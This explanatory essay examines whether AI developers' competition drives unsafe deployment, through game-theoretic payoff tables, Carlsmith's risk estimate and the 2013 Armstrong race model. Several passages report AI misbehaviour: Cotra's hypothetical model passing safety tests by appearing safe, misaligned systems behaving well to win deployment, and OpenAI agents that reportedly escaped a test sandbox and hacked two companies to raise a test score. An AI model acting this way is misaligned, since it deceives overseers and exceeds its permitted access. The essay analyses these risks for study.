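# Competitive deployment as a premise in AI risk arguments and race models

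## What the premise says and the ideas needed to test it

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, staff and investment. Many writers who expect AI to cause a catastrophe claim, as one step in their argument, that this competition would lead at least one developer to deploy a system before it was safe, even if most developers were careful. The competitive deployment premise is that claim, together with the assumption that the competition can be taken as given.

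Suppose two developers, A and B, have each trained a new model of about the same ability. A's testers have seen its model do things nobody authorised and want three more months to find out why. If A waits, it loses three months of sales, and B may sign up the customers A was counting on. If A releases now, it keeps its place in the market but accepts some chance of an accident. B's model also has problems, so B faces the same choice.

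OpenAI faced a version of this in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Developers do sometimes wait, but such cases don't refute the premise, because it requires only one developer that doesn't.

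It helps to split the premise into four claims:

- (a) Several developers can build the system.
- (b) Releasing earlier, or with less caution, pays the developer that does it.
- (c) One developer's restraint does not stop the others.
- (d) One may take (a), (b) and (c) as given.

Claim (a) is the easiest to defend at present. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

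Claim (b), that moving quickly brings an advantage, is less certain than it seems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the usual reasons for it. The first company to market can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce data, hardware and researchers. But latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research, learn what the market wants, and wait until regulators have decided on rules. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, concede that a first-mover advantage in AI may not exist, and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios in which it does.

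Investors don't always punish delay, either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was delaying its next model. One price movement after one announcement is little evidence of how much a delay eventually harms a company, but it is enough reason to test claim (b) against evidence.

The evidence for claim (c) is testimony from the developers' own employees. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports their view that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, agrees that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but says that recruitment pushes the other way.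 Recruits who choose Anthropic for some safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and it does not show whether rivals would copy anything as costly as a long delay.

Most of the dispute is about (d). Amodei calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, and wants to slow the pace instead. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and signal seriousness to China, followed by a hard push for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing. Neither Amodei nor Lifland doubts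 that the race exists or that it is close, but they disagree about how much of it anyone can change.

### What "given" can mean

A writer who takes competition as given may be describing only the present. The petition's signatories, for example, report the pressure they work under, but they also ask the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI down. They probably wouldn't ask for this if they thought the pressure was permanent. One can therefore accept (a), (b) and (c) as true this year and still reject (d) as a prediction.

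Other writers do mean the premise as a prediction. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement for AI would be extremely unstable, because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lag could leave them behind for good. Hunter Ash wrote in a social media post, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." Such a forecast needs reasons to think that treaties, mergers, laws and changes in what buyers want would all fail to alter the race. Evidence that competition is fierce now doesn't provide those reasons, and Aschenbrenner's argument covers only treaties.

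Someone building a mathematical model may call a condition "given" without claiming anything about whether people could change it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) fixes the number of competing teams and the hostility between them, then recommends that teams merge and build trust, which would change both.

Writers who cite a model can mistake its simplifying assumptions for forecasts. For example, a model may show that five hostile teams run a high risk of disaster. A writer who cites it as proof that disaster is likely whatever anybody does has added a claim that the modellers didn't make.

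### Payoffs, equilibria and harm to outsiders

A payoff is what a developer gains or loses in an outcome, by its own valuation, and can include things other than money. When the outcome is uncertain, modellers average the possible payoffs, weighted by probability. For example, a release that earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1 has an expected payoff of 4. As a worst case, Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they were motivated only by profit. They don't find this assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true.

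A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome. For example, two developers who both release too early may be in equilibrium even though each would prefer that both had waited.

An externality is a harm that falls on others, so whoever causes it leaves it out of their decision. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault. Bad brakes can hurt pedestrians as well as the people in the car. With AI, the outsiders could be most of the world. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developer's staff too, so a developer that cared only about itself would still count part of the loss, but it would leave out nearly all of the harm to others.

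Externalities and competition are separate causes of carelessness, but they are easy to confuse. A developer with no rivals would still risk other people's lives if it bore none of the harm. Rivals can also push each other into dangers that fall only on themselves, as athletes do when they take harmful drugs to keep up. And competition can trap companies in a way that benefits everyone else. In a price war, every seller would like all the sellers to stop cutting prices, but customers are better off when the cuts continue.

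### Two games that differ in one payoff

A and B can each delay for testing or release now, and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by releasing. So A does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by delaying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition for a prisoner's dilemma as $T > R > P > S$, where $T$ is the payoff of the only player to defect (here, to release now), $R$ is what each gets if both cooperate, $P$ is what each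 gets if both defect, and $S$ is the payoff of the only player to cooperate. Mutual defection is then the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the payoff for being the only company to release early, $T$, falls from 4 to 2, and everything else stays the same. This could happen because a regulator fines any company that releases without testing while its competitors wait, or because customers shun that company.

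| Assurance game | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A releases now** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by delaying if B delays (3 against 2), but still does better by releasing if B releases (1 against 0). The same is true for B. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both delay and one in which both release, and both developers prefer the first. This is called an assurance game, or stag hunt.

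What A does in the second game depends on how far it trusts B. Let $p$ be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will delay. Delaying is then worth $3p$ to A, and releasing is worth $2p + (1 - p)$, or $1 + p$, so delaying is better when $p$ is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, delaying is worth $3p$ and releasing $1 + 3p$, so releasing is better however much A trusts B. Askell and colleagues use this comparison to identify several factors that make cooperation more likely, including trust. Another is a smaller loss for a developer that delays alone. If the payoff for delaying alone in the assurance game rises from 0 to 0.5, delaying is better for A when $p$ is above one third.

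The two tables also show that claim (b) is ambiguous. "Haste pays" can mean that hurrying is the better choice against a rival who is hurrying, which is true in both games, or against a rival who is waiting, which is true only in the prisoner's dilemma. The strong conclusion, that someone will release early whatever the others do, requires both to be true.

Claim (c) depends on the same payoff. Suppose A could publicly commit to a delay before B chose. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would release and get 4. In the assurance game, B would delay, because delaying would earn it 3 and releasing only 2, so A's restraint would have stopped its rival from releasing. Whether restraint is futile depends partly on what early release earns, so a writer can't assert (c) as a fact separate from (b).

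Both tables describe a single choice, but developers choose repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition lets players build trust and punish betrayal, so one-shot games make the outlook seem worse than it is. They add that the race may come closer to a single round if AI advances very fast, a caveat that matters more in 2026 than it did in 2019.

### Which game, and who decides

Axios calls the present race a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Whether it is one depends on the size of certain payoffs, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) identify in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries, not companies, racing to build AI that can substitute for human thinking at most tasks. The winner gets $V_1$ and the other country gets $V_2$. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the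 country on the slower, safer path wins with probability $x$, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each country loses $c$ because of the added danger.

If both countries are going slowly and one speeds up, its chance of winning rises from $0.5$ to $1 - x$, so it gains $(0.5 - x)(V_1 - V_2)$ and loses $c$. If the gain is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is larger, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and $x$ is 0.3, the gain is 16. With a shared loss of 15, neither country has a reason to hold back in a single round. With a shared loss of 17, restraint is stable once each country trusts the other to hold back.

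Mutual racing is an equilibrium in either case, because once one country accelerates, both bear the cost $c$ whatever the other does. This result depends on the assumption that one racer creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list that assumption among those later work could change, along with the assumption that coming second carries no advantage.

The August 2026 post describes a choice between building and not building, with a payoff of zero if nobody builds. Someone who builds alone gains $W$ if the system is under control and loses $D$ if it isn't. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the probability of disaster exceeds $W / (W + D)$. That threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The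 researcher Katja Grace had made a similar argument in earlier posts. The arithmetic is sound, but the ratio of $D$ to $W$ depends on what the people in charge value. One reader of the post objected that rapid success might let an individual leader live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed this could set $W$ high enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Even in an assurance game, each side has to verify that the other has stopped.

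All these numbers are fixed parameters, which a modeller takes as given instead of explaining. A fuller model would derive the 4 in the first table, for example, from factors such as the law, the customers and the number of rivals, so it could change when they did. Askell and colleagues reason this way when they ask why drug companies, which also profit from getting to market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Being early is still worth a lot in that industry, but much less if the drug is unsafe.

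The following sections vary three quantities that writers on AI catastrophe usually hold fixed: the number of competitors, what each gains by being first, and what each loses if things go wrong. They check which conclusions still hold after each change.

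## The argument that unsafe AI will be deployed anyway

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most detailed arguments that AI could end in catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considers whether, by 2070, people will build AI systems that permanently take power away from humanity. He divides the argument into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The product of these probabilities is therefore the chance that all six premises are true.

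The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power.

| Premise | Probability | Part that competition plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | None |
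| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Small, since the main incentive is their usefulness |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | One of several reasons why developers might accept a dangerous system |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Reckless developers put pressure on cautious ones |
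| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Safer systems are at a disadvantage if safety costs performance |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | None |

The product is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10 percent, without new figures for the separate premises. He doesn't treat any of these numbers as firm. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also invites readers to put in their own forecasts of AI progress. Someone who now regards premise 1 as certain, and changes nothing else, gets 7.9 percent.

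### Where competition enters

Carlsmith's reasons for premise 2 are mostly about usefulness, although the premise sounds as if it were about competition. Many valuable tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world, and even a company with no rivals would want those tasks done. The 20 percent chance he gives the premise of being false mainly reflects doubt about whether systems with these abilities will be needed.

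Competition matters more when developers decide whether to deploy a system, which for Carlsmith means moving it out of testing and into a position of real influence. He begins with the objection that people would avoid unsafe technology. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes, and no one would make money from a cleaning robot that killed cats. Accidents are also expensive for the companies responsible. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion for the direct costs of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

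He therefore doesn't expect developers to deploy systems that visibly misbehave, but he worries about systems that do excellent work in testing and would seek power later, in circumstances the tests didn't cover. His analogy is a breed of chimpanzee, engineered to be smarter than people, that will design vaccines and military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. Some of the temptation to use the chimpanzees comes from rivals, since a politician or general who refuses their help may lose to one who accepts it, but a government facing a pandemic would want the vaccine even if it had no rivals.

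Externalities make a reckless decision to deploy more likely, and Carlsmith compares them to the externalities of carbon emissions. A large enough AI disaster would also hurt the people who caused it, but a single release may add only slightly to the danger, and these small risks accumulate over many releases.

Competition can create a feedback loop. A developer that would have spent longer on safety if its lead were secure takes more risk to keep that lead. Its rivals then take more risk too, which increases the pressure on everyone. Carlsmith qualifies this argument with Askell and colleagues' example of drug companies, and says that whether AI developers will behave differently is an empirical question.

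The number of developers also matters, even if none of them is racing. Developers differ in how dangerous they think their systems are and in how much danger they will accept. As more of them become able to build APS systems, it becomes more likely that at least one will be overconfident or reckless enough to deploy an unsafe one. Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction.

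Some versions of the argument leave out the decision to deploy. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, matches Carlsmith's premises with her review's own claims, and premise 2 has no counterpart. Her outline goes from capable systems to unintended goals, then to power-seeking and the loss of human control. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals designers set, and more speculative evidence that they will seek power. Neither finding is evidence about whether a developer that knew a system was dangerous would deploy it anyway.

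### Halving the deployment premise

If a reader thinks Carlsmith overrates the pressure on developers and halves premise 4 from 65 to 32.5 percent, the total falls to 2.6 percent. This assumes that the other factors stay the same, and halving any one of them instead would have the same effect on the total.

That assumption is doubtful. Carlsmith names "dysfunctional competitive dynamics" among his reasons for premise 3, because they can make developers willing to deploy systems that they know may be dangerous. Competition also affects premise 5. If safety measures cost money or performance, people who use safer systems to contain dangerous ones are at a disadvantage. Suppose, then, that weaker competition also lowers premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 30 percent each. These figures are invented, but they give

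$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.30 \times 0.325 \times 0.30 \times 0.95 \approx 0.014.$$

The total is now 1.4 percent, little more than half of what it was when only premise 4 changed.

The adjustments needn't all go in the same direction, because each probability depends on the earlier premises being true. Developers under less pressure would reject more of the visibly dangerous systems. The dangerous systems they still deployed would mostly be ones that had fooled careful testers, and these would probably be harder to stop afterwards. If premise 5 rose to 50 percent for this reason, while premise 3 stayed at 30 and premise 4 at 32.5, the total would be 2.4 percent, close to the result of the simple halving.

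Carlsmith himself warns about this kind of calculation. People find it hard to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, so they may treat the premises as less connected than they are. A long list of premises can also lower the answer, because most people are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

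As a partial check, he reduces the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again gets about 5 percent. The 20 percent covers both the harm that deployed systems do and humanity's failure to correct it. Readers who doubt the force of competition can't adjust a separate probability for it in this version.

### The next developer, and the developer that doesn't pause

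In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the leading developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot solve the problem, because suitable computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. Restraint by every powerful developer "just delays this time limit - it does not lift it", unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

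Yudkowsky concludes that whoever first controls a powerful AI system must use it for a "pivotal act", an action that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe system. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. But an AI system that could do this would be extremely dangerous, so its developers would have to solve the safety problem first.

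This argument depends on claim (a) from the previous section, that several developers can build the system, and adds that their number keeps growing. It also depends on a strong form of claim (c), that one developer's restraint doesn't stop the others. It requires little of what people usually mean by competition, since nobody has to profit from being early.

How much the argument proves depends on how long the delay is and what people can do with it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay by Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, offers a way to estimate the length. Carlsmith cites research suggesting that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every 8 months. If the leader stands still, a rival with a fraction $f$ of its computing power catches up after about

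$$8 \log_2(1/f) \text{ months}.$$

A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power needs a little over two years to catch up, and one with a hundredth needs about four and a half. The research gives a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving of the computing power required, so the rival with a tenth might need anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but AI systems that do research could speed it up.

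Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI development for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. He thinks those first years would be the most valuable for safety research. Yudkowsky also sees some value in more time. He thinks humanity could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but that even unlimited time would leave a grave threat if the first critical attempt had to succeed.

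In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many tasks using human feedback. She argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions. The first two are that this training method keeps working as models grow and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. The third, the "racing forward" assumption, is that companies train the most powerful models they can and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity.

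Cotra adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions "not because I believe they are true" but to work out what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover. Racing is therefore a stipulated premise of her scenario. The scenario also doesn't need a rival, since Magma, the company in it, could push ahead out of ambition or curiosity and its model, Alex, would behave in the same way. Anyone who cites her essay as evidence that a takeover is likely needs separate evidence for the racing.

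Cotra also expects that, if enormously powerful AI can be built, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build it, and everyone else will feel at least some pressure to get there first. She thinks people could coordinate to be more careful, but only after much preparation. The worry is more strongly worded in the introduction to an interview recorded in October 2025, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, which describes competitive pressures that "could be irresistible" once AI systems are improving their successors. The AI companies planned to shift AI labour to safety work at that stage, but none had committed to a particular share.

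### Deployment by mistake and deployment under pressure

A developer can deploy a dangerous system either believing it is safe or knowing it is dangerous. These cases depend on competition to very different degrees.

A developer can deploy an unsafe system by mistake even without a competitor. It may be overconfident, or it may have tested the system thoroughly and been unlucky, because the world presents situations that the tests left out. The system may also have deceived it. A misaligned system, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, could recognise that behaving well in testing leads to deployment and more influence. In Cotra's story, Alex passes every safety test for this sort of reason, because its training rewards it for appearing safe and it understands what the testers want to see.

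A system can also get out without anyone deciding to deploy it, which Carlsmith's 2021 report calls "unintentional deployment". In a similar case, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. Axios reports that they hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused its model training. The agents could have escaped in the same way even if OpenAI had no competitors.

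A developer that knows its system is dangerous may deploy it anyway because of competition. It may fear that a rival will take its customers, or that the rival's system will be even more dangerous. But externalities could also lead a monopolist to knowingly deploy a dangerous system, so eliminating competition would remove only part of this risk.

How much risk would remain without competitive pressure is a matter of judgement, and Carlsmith doesn't divide his 65 percent for premise 4 between competitive pressure and mistakes. If mistakes alone would make premise 4 true with probability 0.4, removing all competitive pressure would reduce his overall risk estimate from 5.1 to 3.2 percent. If that probability were only 0.1, the estimate would fall to 0.8 percent. Some risk remains without the competitive deployment premise in both cases, but about four times as much in the first.

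Competitive pressure also causes mistakes, because a hurried developer tests less. Cotra expects developers to face strong pressure to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically, partly because whoever pulls ahead could gain a large economic or military advantage. She also mentions the chance to reduce disease, poverty and carbon emissions, which would tempt a developer the same way even if it had no rivals. An agreement to slow down would therefore prevent some mistakes, but not those of a developer that had plenty of time and still misunderstood its system.

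The distinction affects which remedies would work. A developer that sees the danger but feels trapped by competition has a reason to sign an agreement that binds its rivals, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary does not. As Carlsmith points out in his 2026 essay, such a developer may rush whatever the others do, and may not want a world in which everyone slows down. A law could still restrain it. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about domestic regulation that lets companies keep competing but requires them to prove to a neutral third party that their next system is safe. He is less hopeful about a similar arrangement between countries, which have no government above them.

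### Are the incentives really so strong?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people worried about AI often exaggerate the forces behind it, treating any force above zero as if it were unlimited (*Let's think about slowing down AI*, 2022). They dismiss a regulation as worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, and a delay if it can't last forever. They weigh any finite disincentive to building dangerous AI against "omnipotent economic incentives". Grace admits that this diagnosis may be unfair, but showing that an incentive to deploy exists still doesn't show that it outweighs the reasons not to.

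She also argues that AI which would probably ruin its own creators is, for them, a worthless product. People might build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to. This doesn't cover cases in which the people in charge would benefit before the damage arrived, or cared more about scientific success than about the distant future. For those cases Grace turns to technologies that do seem valuable, and lists many that people have slowed down or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics:

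- Medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s.
- Nuclear energy and fracking.
- Genetics, including genetically modified food and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work.
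- Nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, though Grace wonders whether these are simply not useful.
- Human cloning and the genetic modification of people.
- New recreational drugs, geoengineering, and much research on human subjects.

Some of these items count more strongly against the competitive deployment premise than others. The strep A ban shows that a national regulator can stop valuable work in its own country, but it is weak evidence of how rivals beyond its reach would act. Geoengineering would cool the planet for everyone, so a country that held back would not fall behind. Human genetic modification is a better test. Grace says that countries have barely pursued it, even though it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. But any advantage would take decades to arrive because the children would have to grow up first, whereas an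 AI company can gain customers within weeks.

The premise also requires only one exception to restraint, and Grace's list contains exceptions. A scientist in China, for example, edited the genes of human babies and went to prison for it. The restraint was still worth having because one such experiment doesn't endanger the world, whereas one sufficiently dangerous AI system might. But a lone scientist can't train a frontier model, which currently takes enormous data centres and specialised chips from a handful of suppliers, so exceptions are easier to prevent.

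Those who think AI is different can reply that its rewards are much larger than those of a technology like human cloning. Carlsmith accepts part of this reply, though in 2021 he cited nuclear power and human cloning as examples of restraint. In a 2026 essay, he predicts that the incentives for illegal AI development will be stronger than those for other kinds of research that governments ban, and refers to "extreme commercial and geopolitical incentives" to continue.

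They can also reply that the dangers of AI are harder to see. Everyone can recognise a nuclear accident, but an AI system that is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm looks the same as a safe one. Cotra expects optimists and pessimists to keep citing the same evidence for years. If developers find bad behaviour and train it out, optimists will see progress, while pessimists will suspect that the system has learned what testers look for. Even clear warnings may not prompt enough action. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

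The July 2026 escape was easy to see, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt. A temporary pause at one company is evidence against the idea that commercial incentives outweigh every warning, though it doesn't show that the industry would give up a valuable product.

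Hidden danger is a reason to expect developers to deploy unsafe AI by mistake, even if there were only one developer. To show that developers who understand the danger will deploy anyway, a defender of the premise has to argue that the rewards are larger than what the developers themselves expect to lose.

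## The 2013 race model, step by step

A developer that understands the danger of its own system has to weigh the gains from winning against the losses from a disaster, and judge how much cutting corners would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues published a small mathematical model of this problem in October 2013, in a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016, so many later writers give that date.

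### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, representing its talent, money and other resources. This is a random number between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

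Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.7, while team B has a capability of 0.9 and chooses 0.3. A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6. B wins although it is less capable, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. A's higher safety level does not reduce that chance, because A never finishes.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival succeeds safely, where $e$ is enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

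A team's enmity, $e$, depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be, as well as on how it feels about its rivals. Suppose it values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 40 and a disaster at −20. A rival's success is then 60 worse than its own and a disaster is 120 worse, so $e$ is 60/120, or 0.5. If the team revises its value for a disaster to −500, $e$ falls to 60/600, or 0.1, even though its feelings about its rivals haven't changed. A writer who thinks that disaster means extinction, and that developers know this, should therefore be wary of quoting results for $e = 1$.

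The maximum capability, $\mu$, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If $\mu$ is 10, that point is a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest if it takes no precautions and the strongest takes all of them.

### If nobody knows who is ahead

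Armstrong and colleagues solve the model three times, under different assumptions about what the teams know. In the no-information case, teams don't even know their own capability. This seemed realistic to the researchers in 2013 because organisations knew their resources, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

All the teams are then in the same position, so suppose they all choose the same safety level $s$. Each wins with probability $1/n$. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, $\varepsilon$.

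The benefit is that the team overtakes any rival that would have beaten it by less than $\varepsilon$. The chance that this decides the race is about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to the team, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth $s(1 - e)$, so the team gains the difference, $se$, by overtaking. The expected benefit is therefore about $\varepsilon se/\mu$.

The team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and its victory is now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

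In equilibrium, no team gains by moving its safety slightly up or down, so the benefit and the cost are equal:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

The safety level is the importance of capability ($\mu$) divided by the product of enmity ($e$) and the number of teams ($n$). It can't exceed 1, so every team chooses complete safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Otherwise the probability of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

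The derivation also shows why extra teams add danger in this model. A team gains the same amount from a small cut in safety whatever $n$ is, but its expected loss shrinks as $n$ grows. With ten teams, the added danger hurts the team only in the tenth of races it would have won anyway, whereas with two teams it does so in half of all races.

With five teams, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent and each team's expected payoff is one fifth of 0.4, or 0.08. If they all chose complete safety, each would expect 0.2. But a team that expected the others to do so would gain by cutting its own safety a little, so the teams' incentives lead to a worse outcome for all of them, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

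With only two teams and the same values of $\mu$ and $e$, the formula gives a safety level of 1 and no risk. Neither team skimps on safety, even though they are bitter rivals, only the winner gets anything, and no law restrains them. In this model, competition doesn't always lead someone to deploy an unsafe system.

### If teams know their own capability

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, $x$, but not its rivals'. Strong teams can afford more care than weak ones. A strong team would probably win anyway, so if it cuts its safety it mostly makes its own victories more dangerous. A weak team would seldom win without taking risks, so it has less to lose. Balancing small gains and losses as before, Armstrong and colleagues find

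$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and $e = 1$, each team's safety level is half its capability.

A more capable team still gets a higher score after paying for its extra precautions, so the most capable team always wins. The risk therefore depends on how strong the strongest team is likely to be. When $\mu$ is below $en - e + 1$, the probability of disaster is

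$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)(en - e + 1)},$$

and when $\mu$ is at or above that value, it is

$$\frac{(en - e + 1)^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}.$$

With two teams, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the stronger team has an average capability of 4/3. Its average safety level is half that, 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three risk of disaster.

### If everyone knows everything

In the public-information case, every team knows every other team's capability, and the key quantity is the leader's advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team must choose a level below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth slightly less than $s - \Delta$ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$. The leader sets its safety level to $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1,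 and wins.

So the leader can spend its lead on safety. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the second team is less eager to overtake, so the leader can choose 0.6. Averaged over all the leads that chance might produce, the probability of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{(n+1)e}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{e}{\mu}\right)^{n+1}\right]$$

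when $\mu$ is at least $e$. When $\mu$ is smaller, the factor in square brackets drops out.

Armstrong and colleagues present their results as curves. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
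| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

The range is wide. Using the model to forecast a disaster would first require measuring enmity and $\mu$ for real AI companies, which Armstrong and colleagues don't try to do.

### Can information make a race more dangerous?

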